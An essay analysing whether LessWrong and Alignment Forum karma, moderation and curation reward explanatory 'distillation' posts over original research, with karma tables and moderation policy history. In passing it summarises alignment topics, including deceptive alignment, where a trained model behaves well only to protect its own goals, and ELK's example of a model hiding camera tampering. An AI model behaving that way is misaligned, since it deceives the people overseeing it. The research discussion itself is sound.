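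The original question is still meaningful despite this overlap. McDougall's illustrated piece on induction heads and Christiano's "What failure looks like" are plainly different kinds of post, even if many others fall between them. A researcher with a free month has to decide whether to explain something or investigate something, and may well consider which will earn more recognition.

### An original work that may have been a synthesis

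"Risks from Learned Optimization", by Evan Hubinger and co-authors, is one of the best-known pieces of alignment theory. Developers usually train a machine-learning model by adjusting it until it scores well on some measure. The paper is about what happens if the resulting model itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, and that goal differs from the one its developers used to select it. Hubinger discussed the work in 2021 on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. Many people read the paper as an original contribution.

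A commenter on *Subdivisions for Useful Distillations?*, a newcomer's post about how to write distillations, considered "Risks from Learned Optimization" to be a distillation itself, because it drew together mental models that many people in alignment were already using. The commenter also ranked it among the most valuable distillations the field had produced.

This surprised the newcomer, who had found the work "particularly thick" on first reading and had written an explainer, full of jokes and analogies, of its opening part. If the commenter was right, the newcomer had explained a work that was already a distillation. Experienced researchers could recognise their own ideas in the text, but all of those ideas were new to a beginner.

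This is one person's recollection of what insiders already believed, and it is open to dispute. Turning vague shared intuitions into definitions that people can argue about may count as original work, especially if nobody had published the intuitions.

If readers tend to remember successful syntheses as original work, comparisons between explanatory and original posts will underrate the explanatory ones. In an invented example, voters don't care about type, and there are ten posts of each. Eight posts in each group get 30 karma and two get 200, for an average of 64. A few years later, everyone remembers the two successful explanatory posts as original. Anyone who sorts the posts then will find eight explanatory posts averaging 30 karma and twelve original posts averaging about 87. It will look as if voters strongly prefer originality. The median would be 30 in both groups, so it is a safer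 measure here, but it hides the rare big successes.

The same habit would give the writers of the best syntheses a reputation as original thinkers, and the posts still called distillations would mostly be the weaker ones. An aspiring explainer looking for someone to imitate might conclude that nobody earns a strong reputation by explaining.

It is just as easy to define explanation too broadly. Almost every good post builds on earlier ideas, so an advocate of explanation could count nearly all of them as explanatory. Under one distillation course's categories, distillation included translating research on the inner workings of AI models into the language of chaos theory and back. This confused a reader who thought the word meant re-presenting a single existing work, and the person who devised the categories admitted to having low confidence in them. A definition that broad would include a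 lot of inventive work, so explanatory posts would probably score better. Anyone comparing scores should therefore decide how to classify each post before looking at its karma.

### How "distillation" came to suggest a beginner

The reviewer of Wentworth's post who found many later distillations "kinda meh" attributed this to people writing them in order to learn. The reviewer considered this a reasonable way to learn and had probably recommended it in the past, but thought the resulting posts had lowered the average quality of posts labeled as distillations.

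The reviewer didn't think this counted against Wentworth, who had asked for *distillers*, people who would invest in the necessary skills. Contests and training exercises produce distillations, but not necessarily people who specialise in writing them. The reviewer also wasn't sure that Wentworth had caused the wave, since people seemed ready for one anyway.

Beginners had plenty of encouragement to write distillations. The moderator who featured *Call For Distillers* recommended distillation as a way for newcomers to the field to start contributing. Wentworth advised would-be independent distillers to choose some research and begin, though he warned that they might need practice before their work was very good. An EA Forum comment on the profile of the user grant described even a "good-not-great" distillation by a newcomer as directly valuable, as long as a senior researcher checked it for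 errors.

*Subdivisions for Useful Distillations?* is by a newcomer who had followed this kind of advice and then attended workshops at SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, in a group led by Wentworth. When asked there, Wentworth said he still believed in distillation, but that a growing number of distillations merely regurgitated the source or cut it down to its main insights. Another researcher, who had written a fair number of distillations, thought most of those on the site, including many of their own, had been useful learning exercises but "completely useless for most other people".

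A label can lose its value this way without anyone becoming a worse writer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that skilled writers produce ten of the twenty posts labelled as distillations in a year, so a reader has a 50% chance of opening a skilled one. The next year, beginners add another forty, and the chance falls to 10 in 60, or 17%. Skilled writers then drop the label from five of their posts because it puts readers off, which leaves 5 skilled posts out of 55, or 9%. Readers can sensibly learn to skip posts with the label, but they will miss the five good ones.

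Searching titles for "distillation" therefore turns up a lot of beginners' work and misses many of the best explainers. Soon after Wentworth's call, the blogger Scott Alexander published a long account of a debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano about how suddenly AI might become powerful. A commenter on the call mentioned it and added, "My god is he good." The post's title, "Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds", doesn't include "distillation".

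The word "distillation" can also mislead readers about what a post contains. One commenter pointed out that chemists distill a liquid to concentrate it, whereas a good explanation of a dense proof adds examples and diagrams and often explains the same point from several angles. Another proposed "dilution & blending" as more accurate. Wentworth told his student that a distillation should often be longer than its source. A long tutorial labeled a "distillation" may annoy readers who expect a quick summary, while readers who want a tutorial may never open it.

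Some people dislike the term. carboniferous_umbraculum found it off-putting and wondered why alignment needed a special word for what other fields call writing, teaching or explaining. Another commenter suggested "explainer", which doesn't imply brevity.

### Testing the view

If skill matters more than type, distillations by beginners should score low and those by skilled explainers should score high. The two scores given earlier fit this. A distillation written for SERI MATS got 15 karma, and "Finite Factored Sets in Pictures" got 174. But these are only two posts, by different writers on different subjects, and the higher-scoring one also has pictures and no off-putting label.

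The argument also risks being circular, because if we judge skill mainly by karma, skilled explainers will get high karma by definition. A fair test needs another measure of quality. One commenter advised distillers to improve their drafts by watching a member of their intended audience read while thinking aloud, and noting where the reader gets stuck. Researchers could use the same method to rate finished explanations without looking at their karma.

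Skill at explaining also depends on the audience. One of riceissa's commenters noted that a writer may produce an explanation that every expert considers fantastic but beginners can't follow. Expert votes might give it a high score, but a rating based on how much beginners learned would be low.

Saying that voters reward "added insight" could be another way of saying that they reward originality. If an explainer does well only when it includes a new argument or a criticism of its source, voters may be rewarding the original part. The view is more interesting if making an old idea clearer, with a better example or a revealing picture, is enough for an explainer to do well. Wentworth considered inventing new examples one of the hardest parts of a distiller's job. Another commenter didn't understand how anyone could come up with useful mathematics without already having examples and an intuitive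 story in mind. If most researchers do have them, a distiller's new example may often be one the original author knew and left out.

Language models have probably made routine summaries less valuable. When GPT-3 was the obvious model to try, a commenter on *At what point can large language models start to do distillation* suggested training it on forum posts to see whether it could distill them, and expected the results to be mostly entertaining. Readers can now get a usable summary of most posts from a language model in seconds. Human explainers therefore have to offer something more, which makes their skill more important, but this doesn't show that voters reward that skill equally in every type of post.

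If the type of post hardly matters, an explainer and an original post of equal quality should get about the same karma. People who emphasise audience size would expect the explainer to get more, and people who think voters overlook the work of explaining would expect it to get less.

Comparing explainers and original posts by the same author would be a fairer test, because the writer's general ability and following would be roughly constant. Following matters for someone like Alexander, whose many regular readers might vote for anything he wrote. The comparison still wouldn't be conclusive, since an author may be better at one kind of writing or save the most exciting subjects for original work. The effect of the label would be easier to test. A site could randomly show readers the same post with or without "distillation" in the title, then compare how many in each group opened it and how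 many of those voted for it.

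## What vote totals show about explainers, syntheses and original posts

Nobody appears to have run that experiment, but every post's score is public, so some rougher comparisons are possible. A score isn't a count of voters, because some people's votes count for more than others'.

### What one vote is worth

An ordinary vote on LessWrong is worth one point, or two if the voter has at least 1,000 karma. Holding the button down casts a strong vote instead, and its value depends more heavily on the voter's karma. The LessWrong user jimrandomh and others list 16 levels, including these:

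| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

If five users with 10,000 karma each strongly upvote a technical post, and 40 newcomers give an explainer ordinary upvotes, the technical post gets 45 points and the explainer gets 40. This weighting puts explainers at a disadvantage, since the readers they help most are often new. A beginner with no karma can add only one point, even with a strong vote.

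Experienced users have much less of an advantage in ordinary votes. If all 45 of these readers cast ordinary votes, the five would contribute 10 points and the forty would contribute 40. Vote weight also rises slowly at high karma levels. A strong vote is worth 9 points from someone with 10,000 karma and 13 points from someone with 100,000.

Alignment Forum karma gives some idea of what researchers think. If they value explanatory posts less than other readers do, those posts should keep a smaller share of their LessWrong score on the Alignment Forum than other posts do. One synthesis, "AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions", kept a larger share than three other posts. The Alignment Forum's *Deception* page gives it 27 points, 51% of the 53 it had on LessWrong's *Deceptive Alignment* page in April 2025. By the same calculation, Evan Hubinger's "How likely is deceptive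 alignment?" kept 48% (49 of 103), and two popular original posts, "Deep Deceptiveness" and "Model Organisms of Misalignment", kept 39% each. This is only one synthesis, and the two sets of scores may be some months apart.

### How long karma keeps a post visible

According to the LessWrong FAQ, the site ranks recent posts with the same formula as Hacker News, a technology news site where users vote on links. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) gives that formula as:

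score = (votes − 1)^0.8 ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

LessWrong uses karma instead of vote count, and its exponents may differ slightly. With these exponents, age soon outweighs karma. A post with 61 karma after 10 hours would need about 286 after 22 hours to keep the same score. Doubling a post's karma keeps it above a given score for only about 36% longer.

Early votes therefore matter most. A reader can finish a five-minute opinion post and vote on it while it is still near the top of the page, but a 45-minute explainer may have dropped down the page by the time many people have read it.

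A post's ranking also depends on its subject. Users can raise or lower the karma that the ranking uses for posts with particular tags, and the site's default settings favour posts about rationality and how the world works. LessWrong's *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* says the team introduced these defaults when AI posts seemed likely to crowd out everything else. The defaults put explainers and original posts about AI at the same disadvantage, but comparing either with a post on another subject would be less fair.

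That announcement described a new default list for logged-in users, with half the posts coming from the old ranking and half from a recommendation engine. The team required the engine to take 50% of its choices from posts more than a year old and another 30% from posts between 30 days and a year old. That reserved about 40% of the whole list for posts at least a month old, which ought to help explainers that don't go out of date.

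Those explainers may still not gain much karma. The team found that people vote much less on older posts, though the team wasn't sure that people value them less. In an early test, the engine raised the click rate on recommendations by 20–30%, but it did so by showing people the posts with the most sensational titles. Votes didn't help the team correct this, because people voted on those posts at least as readily as on newer ones.

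The karma scores of old posts often barely change. A distillation of Hubinger's post had 24 karma in April 2025 and still had 24 in May 2026. But "The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled", an original post from January 2024, had 258 in April 2025 and later reached 290, so comparing scores recorded at about the same time is safer.

### Posts that call themselves distillations

In May 2026, eleven posts on LessWrong's *Distillation & Pedagogy* page were titled as distillations of a particular work or idea. The count excludes contest announcements, essays about distillation and periodic lists of new material from AISafety.info.

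| Post | Year | Minutes to read | Karma |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shard Theory in Nine Theses: a Distillation and Critical Appraisal" | 2022 | 18 | 150 |
| "Infra-Bayesianism Distillation: Realizability and Decision Theory" | 2022 | 18 | 42 |
| "Distillation of 'Do language models plan for future tokens'" | 2024 | 6 | 26 |
| "Distillation of 'How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment?'" | 2022 | 10 | 24 |
| "How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified? [Distillation post]" | 2022 | 8 | 22 |
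| "Jan Kulveit's Corrigibility Thoughts Distilled" | 2023 | 5 | 22 |
| "Abram Demski's ELK thoughts and proposal – distillation" | 2022 | 16 | 19 |
| "A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories (for SERI MATS)" | 2022 | 10 | 15 |
| "Distilled – AGI Safety from First Principles" | 2022 | 14 | 11 |
| "How To Know What the AI Knows – An ELK Distillation" | 2022 | 5 | 7 |
| "Distillation Of DeepSeek-Prover V1.5" | 2024 | 3 | 4 |

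The median is 22. The mean is 31, but it falls to 19 without the post on shard theory, which also criticises the theory.

The page is incomplete because users apply tags by hand. Some people added this tag to other users' posts and some added it to their own, according to LessWrong's tagging record. At least three self-described distillations don't have the tag: one about eliciting latent knowledge (70 karma) and two about infra-Bayesianism and related work (29 and 19). Including them leaves the median at 22.

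Whether 22 is low depends on how ordinary alignment posts from the same period scored. Eight of the eleven distillations date from 2022, and those eight have a median of 20.5. LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* page lists 56 posts from that year. In June 2026, the five that are clearly explainers had a median of 19, and the other 51 had a median of 29. On the *Deceptive Alignment* page, the 17 posts from 2022 other than the distillation had a median of 39 in April 2025, and the 56 posts from 2023 had a median of 27.

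Labelled distillations therefore scored below the typical alignment post, but the evidence is weak. The gap between 20.5 and 29 is smaller than a single strong vote from a user with 10,000 karma. Two of the eight distillations from 2022 scored above 29. If each had an even chance of doing so, two or fewer would score that high about 14% of the time, so the result could easily be luck. The topic pages also aren't random samples. The page on eliciting latent knowledge includes many entries to a prize contest, some of which few people had reason to read.

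### Explanatory posts without the label

Some explanatory posts that aren't labelled as distillations have received far more karma. In May 2026, "Models Don't 'Get Reward'", a five-minute explanation of what reward does in machine learning, had 348 karma. "Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques" had 251, and "AI in 2025: gestalt", an overview of the year, had 248.

For comparison, LessWrong's fifty highest-scoring posts of 2024 have between 267 and 612 karma, and the top fifty of 2025 have between 304 and 785. "Models Don't 'Get Reward'" came out in 2022, but its score would have put it on either list. The 2025 overview did not make the 2025 list, but the 2024 list includes a synthesis, "Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods", with 305 karma. None of the hundred titles contains the word "distillation".

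A fair comparison with all the labelled posts needs more than the best unlabelled ones. Twelve other posts from 2022 on the *Distillation & Pedagogy* page also seem, judging mainly by their titles, to explain existing ideas about AI. Their karma ranges from 3 for a quick-reference sheet to 348 for "Models Don't 'Get Reward'", with a median of 39. That is nearly twice the median for that year's labelled distillations and about the same as the typical 2022 post on deceptive alignment.

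This count suggests that explanation by itself doesn't lower a post's score much, if at all. It doesn't show whether the label puts readers off or whether less experienced writers are more likely to use it. Someone else might classify a few of the twelve differently.

Karma varies just as widely among syntheses, and one that saves readers a lot of searching can still get very little. Neel Nanda's annotated list of favourite papers on the inner workings of AI models had 144 karma in May 2026, and a comparison of several methods for testing explanations of those workings had 73. Segerie's long survey of safety strategies had 41. A digest of seven months of AI safety discussion had 25, and "Key paths, plans and strategies to AI safety success" had 17. "AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey", posted as a link to an academic paper, had 15 in April 2025.

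### Six ideas and the posts that explain them

A more direct comparison is between an original post and explanations of the same idea. The scores in each row come from the same month, except those for posts about reward, which are two months apart.

| Idea | Original post | Explanatory posts | Date of scores | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Agency Architecture | 80 | 167 | February 2026 | Explainer |
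| Likelihood of deceptive alignment | 103 | 24 | April 2025 | Original |
| What reward does in training | 385 | 348 | March and May 2026 | Original, narrowly |
| Shard theory | 261 | 167 and 150 | March 2026 | Original |
| Infra-Bayesianism | 111 | 140 for the highest, 16–66 for most others | May 2026 | One explainer |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 230 | 70, 22, 7 and 5 | June 2026 | Original |

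In four of the six cases, the original scored higher than its highest-scoring explainer. But people tend to explain ideas that have already attracted attention, so the originals in a comparison like this will usually have scores well above average. An explainer can score lower than a famous original and still score higher than most posts.

**Open Agency Architecture** is a proposal for AI whose safety people could check with mathematical proofs. The researcher davidad set it out in a four-minute post in December 2022. A 21-minute explainer, "Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment: An In-Depth Explanation", followed four months later. On LessWrong's *Open Agency Architecture* page, the explainer has more than twice the karma of the original (169 to 80 in September 2025). The original was so short that the explainer had plenty to add. Davidad's own later and longer account, "A list of core AI safety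 problems and how I hope to solve them", reached 165, so readers may have wanted more detail regardless of who wrote it.

By contrast, Hubinger's original post on deceptive alignment has more than four times the karma of its distillation, even though the original takes an hour to read and the distillation takes ten minutes. In the original, Hubinger asked how likely training is to produce a model that behaves well only to protect its own goals. Hubinger was much better known than the distiller, which may partly explain the original's higher score.

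Alex Turner's "Reward is not the optimization target" argued that people misunderstand reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. This changes the model but doesn't necessarily make it pursue high scores. Sam Ringer's "Models Don't 'Get Reward'" makes much the same point in half the reading time and has 90% as much karma. Its short title states the main point, which may have helped, and readers could follow the post without knowing Turner's.

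**Shard theory**, also associated with Turner, describes learned values as many small influences on behaviour, each of which becomes active in particular situations. On LessWrong's *Shard Theory* page, the main introduction has more karma than "Shard Theory: An Overview" and the distillation in nine theses, though these two explanatory posts still rank fourth and fifth among the page's 24 posts from 2022. David Udell, who wrote the overview, also wrote the research team's status report and published the overview more than three weeks before the main introduction, so it isn't a typical explainer of someone else's work. A two-minute April Fools' post announcing "definitive confirmation" of the theory has 170 karma, more than either explanatory post.

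**Infra-Bayesianism** is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions when none of its hypotheses is exactly right. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page lists a beginners' video series with 140 karma, ahead of the original introduction from 2020. Other explainers score much lower, including "A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism" with 66 and "An Elementary Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism" with 16.

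However, the original post in this comparison is itself an introduction. Two posts with more of the mathematics, published the next day, have vote totals of 41 and 22, and the five sections of proofs published with them have 8 each. Most of the explainers have totals at least as high as those of the posts containing the mathematics they explain.

Readers also seem to have wanted explanations of infra-Bayesianism more than they rewarded them. A job advertisement for someone to help communicate the theory has 130 karma, more than any explanation except the video series. Wentworth's offer of $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory has 87, and the announcement of the result has 81. Readers may upvote an advertisement because they hope somebody will do the work, whereas they usually have to read some of an explanation before upvoting it.

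Diffractor and Vanessa, who invented infra-Bayesianism, now use *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* to direct newcomers to Brittany Gelb's "Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism" instead, because their own series uses obsolete notation and wasn't written mainly for teaching. The karma scores don't match this recommendation, since none of Gelb's posts on the topic page has more than 57.

**Eliciting latent knowledge**, or ELK, is the problem of getting an AI model to report the information it has. For example, a model might predict that a security camera will show nothing wrong, while also having information that somebody has tampered with the camera. The Alignment Research Center's report on ELK has 230 karma. The highest-scoring explainer, a 21-minute summary by Marius Hobbhahn, has 70, which is well above the median for posts on the subject that year. The other three explainers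 have 22 or less.

### When one person writes both kinds of post

The topic pages also allow a fairer comparison, between posts by the same author. They include five fairly clear cases in which someone published an explanatory post and an original argument or proposal on the same subject within two weeks of each other.

| Author and subject | Explanatory post | Original post | Days apart |
|---|---|---|---|
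| Rubi J. Hudson on ELK, July 2022 | 19 | 11 | 0 |
| David Matolcsi on infra-Bayesianism, April 2023 | 66 | 22 | 0 |
| Leon Lang on shard theory, January 2023 | 86 | 31 | 3 |
| David Udell on shard theory, August 2022 | 167 | 47 | 14 |
| Robert_AIZI on a paper about latent knowledge, December 2022 | 13 | 50 | 5 |

The explanatory post has more karma in four of the five pairs, and in three of those it has at least 2.7 times as much. Hudson published a distillation of another researcher's ideas about ELK and an original argument about ELK's computational difficulty within about a minute of each other. The distillation got slightly more karma, even though its title labeled it a distillation.

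Five pairs are too few to settle the question, and the posts in each pair differ in more than type. Lang's explanatory post broke shard theory into separate claims, while Lang's original post proposed a specific experiment that fewer readers would have had reason to care about, which is another example of the audience-size effect. Still, these pairs make it less likely that LessWrong's voters dislike explanation itself. Most of the originals that outscored their explainers by a wide margin came from researchers or organisations with established reputations.

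Audience also seems to affect how much karma explanatory posts get. In December 2024 the user Dalcy published an illustrated summary of a paper on how AI agents learn cause and effect, then an explanation of the paper's proof eight days later. In May 2026 the summary had 75 karma and the explanation of the proof had 28.

### Criticism, length and rising scores

Only one author in the table got less karma for the explanatory post. That author reviewed a paper, then wrote a separate post of reservations about it that got almost four times as much karma. The difference is larger for Fabien Roger, although the posts are six months apart. Roger's ELK distillation had 7 karma in June 2026, while "What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find", a critical analysis of the same paper, had 166.

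This makes it hard to know how much of the karma for "Shard Theory in Nine Theses" and "Natural Abstractions" was for explanation, since both also contain criticism. But critical posts don't always get high karma. Matolcsi's mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism has 109 karma, while Matolcsi's post in the table, which also criticizes the theory, has 22.

Length doesn't explain the scores in any simple way either. The two highest-scoring labelled distillations are the longest, at 18 minutes each, and the shortest has the lowest score. But the 16-minute distillation has only 19 karma, and the five-minute "Models Don't 'Get Reward'" has more karma than all eleven labelled distillations combined (348 against 342). A longer post may contain more useful explanation, or its author may have been more committed.

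Karma is also hard to compare across years because it tends to rise over time even if readers' opinions don't change. *Revisiting the karma system*, an EA Forum essay, argues that scores are bound to inflate unless the number of posts grows faster than the number of users. Weighted votes can add to this, since users' strong votes count for more as they earn karma. A commenter on *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy* recalls that the EA Forum introduced strong votes in late 2018 and, as far as they knew, never adjusted earlier votes. Scores from before and after the change therefore aren't really on the same scale.

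Karma inflation could explain some of the infra-Bayesian video series' lead, since the series came out two years after the original introduction. It matters much less for the other five ideas, whose main posts are usually only a few months apart. A commenter on *History of LessWrong* suggested using the number of votes to adjust for changes in karma. This removes the effect of vote weights, but it counts upvotes and downvotes alike and doesn't correct for growth in the number of readers.

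### A study using language models as graders

The closest thing to a systematic study of writing quality and karma comes from the EA Forum (Brooks, Botas and Gordon 2025). Alejandro Botas had language models grade every fourth post published since the start of 2024, in chronological order. The models scored each post from 1 to 10, using a marking guide and relevant passages from earlier posts.

One measure, "cooperativeness", covered how intelligible and "appropriately explanatory" a post was, and whether it was honest with the reader. Other measures covered reasoning, evidence and whether the level of detail suited readers' needs. Brooks and colleagues reported that all of these correlated with higher karma, but their written account doesn't give the size of each correlation. They built a writing assistant around these qualities, with AI reviewers that comment on drafts.

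The result fits the view that voters reward skill, but it doesn't show that they prefer explainers. A post's mark for cooperativeness could depend on how clearly it was written, whether it presented a new result or summarized someone else's work. The study had no separate category for explanatory posts.

Using karma to check the graders is also somewhat circular. Botas treated a stronger correlation with karma as a sign that a model was probably measuring quality better, while acknowledging that karma is a flawed stand-in for quality. If voters and language models both favour polished prose over difficult but valuable ideas, their agreement would partly reflect a shared bias. The models also tended to give higher grades to better-known authors. Those authors may write better posts, but they also have more followers to vote for them, so some of the karma that seems to reward clear writing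 may instead reward being well known.

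## What moderators promote and feature

Moderators influence how many voters see a post. If the author is new, they first decide whether to publish it. They then choose whether to put it on the frontpage and whether to curate it. They share the decision to promote it to the Alignment Forum with that forum's members.

### Getting a first post accepted

By 2023 LessWrong's traffic had doubled in a year, and moderators thought the quality of new submissions had dropped. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, the team told users to expect heavier moderation, "especially for newer users". Moderators would have to approve new users' comments before they appeared, and users would need a minimum of somewhere between 1 and 10 karma points to vote. Explanatory posts probably lose a few votes from beginners because of that threshold.

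In the discussion that followed, a moderator compared a first post to an admissions essay and said newcomers should make clear in about three sentences who the post is for and what its main point is. A decent explainer does this anyway. Posts about AI would face a higher standard because so many were arriving. Before writing one, newcomers should read Scott Alexander's "Superintelligence FAQ" and make sure they understood the standard arguments. A draft list of reasons for rejection included failing to acknowledge or build on those arguments.

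The moderators relied on existing explainers to prepare new authors. Explaining an obscure research agenda may be a newcomer's best way to start contributing, because the post shows that its author has learned the background material.

Some would-be authors think LessWrong only wants novelty. In *What's Wrong With LessWrong?*, Isha Yiras Hashem (2026) supposed that the site's important readers want "new insights on AI" and not stories about the author's children. Moderators approved the post as a personal blogpost, and Hashem added a note admitting that the approval somewhat undermined the argument.

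### What curation is worth

Moderators curate about three posts a week, according to LessWrong's FAQ. At that rate they would have picked about 13 of the 748 posts from November 2025, or 1.7%. In November 2026, a member of the site's team charted the history of curation and found that moderators had become much less likely to curate a post in the top 5%, as the numbers of posts, votes and users had all grown.

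The homepage shows the three most recently curated posts, so each stays there for about a week. The mailing list for curated posts has 30,000 subscribers. If half of them open the email about a post, it reaches 15,000 people, about sixteen times the number who opened a typical issue of Shah's newsletter in 2021.

Curation probably raises karma as well. If one in 500 of those 15,000 people gave the post an upvote worth two points (an invented rate), it would gain 60 karma, nearly three times the median score of the labelled distillations. Some of the highest-scoring explanatory posts may therefore have gained part of their karma because a moderator curated them.

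The curation criteria don't require novelty. A post can qualify just by being well written, insightful, instructive or important in some other way. Insight is the closest of these to novelty, but an old insight can be new to most readers. The team also says it basically never curates organisational announcements or news that won't matter in a few years, which makes a weekly digest less likely to be curated.

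Moderators can also curate a sequence, an ordered series of posts, if they think it belongs in the site's intellectual canon. A good set of explanatory posts could qualify. But moderators have hundreds of posts to choose from, so they can wait for one that is both clear and new.

### What moderators have chosen

In the notice on "Call For Distillers", the moderator described the post's message as "well worth getting out there", suggested that newcomers could also expand the wiki pages attached to LessWrong's AI tags, and expressed interest in building more tools for distillation on the site. But the post made an argument of its own, so this encouragement doesn't show how often moderators curate the explainers that people write in response.

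The curation of "Solar Storms" shows a difficulty with featuring accounts of technical subjects. The author had used a language model for some of the research, and a user asked why the post was still curated. A moderator stood by the decision and thought people had talked themselves into believing the post was full of major errors. Another user then pointed to a comment reporting an expert's verdict that the post's plasma physics was "mostly wrong". The moderator, who hadn't seen that comment, tentatively accepted that the post contained more errors than they would have wanted, but thought its central claim was fine. They were no longer sure they endorsed the curation.

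A moderator who doesn't know a subject can judge whether an explanation of it is clear, but not whether it is right. This is also true of original research, but errors in an explainer may go unnoticed for longer because people often read explainers to learn about subjects they don't know.

A podcast gives a rough idea of how often explanatory posts get this kind of attention. *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* carries narrations of every curated post and every post with at least 125 karma. Judging mainly by their titles, 21 consecutive episodes from July and August 2025 divide as follows:

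| Type | Episodes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly explanatory | 1 | "The Problem" |
| Borderline | 3 | "Emotions Make Sense", "METR's Evaluation of GPT-5" |
| Original research, argument or opinion | 11 | "Subliminal Learning", "Make More Grayspaces" |
| Fiction, memoir, interviews, announcements and retrospectives | 6 | "Maya's Escape", "Whence the Inkhaven Residency?" |

"The Problem", by Yudkowsky and several colleagues, introduces the case that AI could cause human extinction. It is among the August episodes of the podcast *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)*. The third borderline post, from the middle of the podcast's run, reports that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in a well-known AI test are probably wrong. "Subliminal Learning", from the July episodes, presents new experiments on how language models pass traits to one another.

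Explanatory posts make up 5% of the podcast's posts on a strict count and 19% on a generous one. The podcast includes both curated and popular posts, so the share among curated posts alone could be higher or lower. If the titles are accurate, moderators curated at most four explanatory posts in that period, because every curated post appears on the podcast. Eleven narrated posts from one week in November 2026 include no clear explainer or synthesis. The closest is a practical guide for AI company employees who want to raise concerns.

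Explanatory posts may be just as rare among all submissions, so these low shares don't show that moderators pass over explanation. Nobody seems to have counted. Long syntheses are sometimes featured. The February 2026 entries in *Explore every episode of the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* include Stephen McAleese's review of a book on AI extinction risk by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The 50-minute recording sets out the core arguments and counterarguments.

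### Promotion to the Alignment Forum

Non-members depend on a member or moderator to promote their LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum. Once a post is on both sites, a vote from someone who can vote on the Alignment Forum changes its score on each.

One researcher, whose co-written post had reached the Alignment Forum, complained that outsiders couldn't tell what promotion required. They didn't know who was looking at their posts or what to do if nobody promoted one, so the process felt like waiting and hoping. The researcher had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference, and expected colleagues to react badly to hearing that they had to post on a rationality site to get into a safety forum.

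An administrator replied that authors could message the team if their post hadn't been promoted after a day, and would get a straight answer within 24 hours. Only one or two people a month were doing this, and the administrator could have handled ten times as many. But giving reasons for every decision would take two or three people working full-time. The administrator thought a queue in which moderators accepted or rejected posts without explanation would leave authors angry and feeling powerless, and the researcher asked whether the current system didn't already work that way.

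Promotion on LessWrong was more or less like acceptance at a conference. One difference that matters to someone writing an explainer is that an unpromoted post is still public and can collect readers, comments and karma, while a rejected paper has no such audience.

Membership is harder to get than promotion. The administrator described a member as more like a curator than an author, and said the team basically never invited anyone without a long record of good contributions to alignment. When the researcher asked whether their record was enough, the administrator said no, unless they added highly relevant papers or had really great references. The team had considered trial memberships but expected people to resent losing access when a trial ended.

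The administrator admitted to a possible blind spot about transparency research, the study of how to make the inner workings of AI models understandable. Much of it appeared in ordinary computer science journals, where the moderators were less likely to see it. If moderators can miss a whole area of original research, they can presumably also miss good explanations of it.

A newcomer's explainer therefore faces its hardest test, moderator review, before it has any votes. If moderators accept it, the author's lack of a reputation doesn't formally bar it from the frontpage or curation. Getting it onto the Alignment Forum is more difficult, because the members who could promote it may already understand the idea and have no personal use for an explainer. The researcher whose work it explains is an obvious exception. If they are a member, they can check it for errors and promote it themselves,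 so it makes sense to send them a draft.

### Explanations written by language models

Moderators have responded to the growing number of AI-written posts with increasingly detailed rules. In the first version of LessWrong's policy, from March 2025, they told authors not to submit AI text with little or no editing. Authors had to add significant value, vouch for everything in the result and avoid the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. As a rough guide, they should spend at least a minute on every 50 words, or 40 minutes on a 2,000-word explainer. Moderators were more lenient about labelled AI text in collapsible sections. LessWrong later added a note barring first-time writers from using any AI text.

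*New LessWrong Editor!*, the 2026 announcement that replaced this policy, acknowledges that it was close to a ban in practice, and that moderators enforced it fairly consistently against new users and very inconsistently against everyone else. Under the current rules, authors must put "LLM output" in a block that names the model. The term covers text that a model wrote, even if a human then edited it, and human text that a model substantially revised. It doesn't cover light editing by a model, or facts, arguments and examples that an author found with a model's help, if the author writes them up in their own words.

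People writing explanatory posts can therefore still use a language model quite heavily. They could ask a model to explain a proof, test their understanding on it and have it suggest examples, then write the post themselves without a label. They can't paste in the model's explanation and polish it. *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, which proposes an alternative rule for LessWrong and similar sites, would allow this if they improved the text before posting it.

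Software now rejects posts that look too much like AI writing outside the labelled blocks, even from established users. Established authors may publish a post made mostly of AI blocks if they are confident people will want to read it. New authors may try, but moderators will probably turn them down. In *a letter to the editor*, a new member who read through the rejected posts to learn what was unacceptable was surprised by how many had broken the rules on AI.

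The moderators' main argument for the rules is that a post serves as its author's testimony, which applies to explanation as much as to research. Readers want to know what the author believes and why, and they may ask. An author who has let a model write a confident sentence may discover, when questioned, that they aren't confident in it at all. A second moderator put more weight on what an author implies by posting a statement, namely that it is interesting and adds something worthwhile to the conversation.

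That second reason comes closest to ruling out AI explanations that are competent but unoriginal. A model's summary of a well-known paper might be free of errors but give readers nothing they couldn't have got by asking the model themselves. A dull summary by a human might fail the same test, but humans write them much more slowly.

Votes may not be enough to filter out such posts. One participant had seen some that were "clearly LLM-slop" reach about 20 karma, roughly what a typical labelled distillation gets. A critic of the rules still wanted to leave the decision to voters and give readers who dislike AI writing a filter. The critic also argued that models save time on routine passages and help people whose first language isn't English. Another user replied that readers use good writing as a sign of good thinking, and would lose that sign if everyone could write well without thinking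 better. The critic became more sympathetic to the policy after this exchange, but would have preferred moderators to measure effort directly, for instance by tracking how long an author spends editing a draft.

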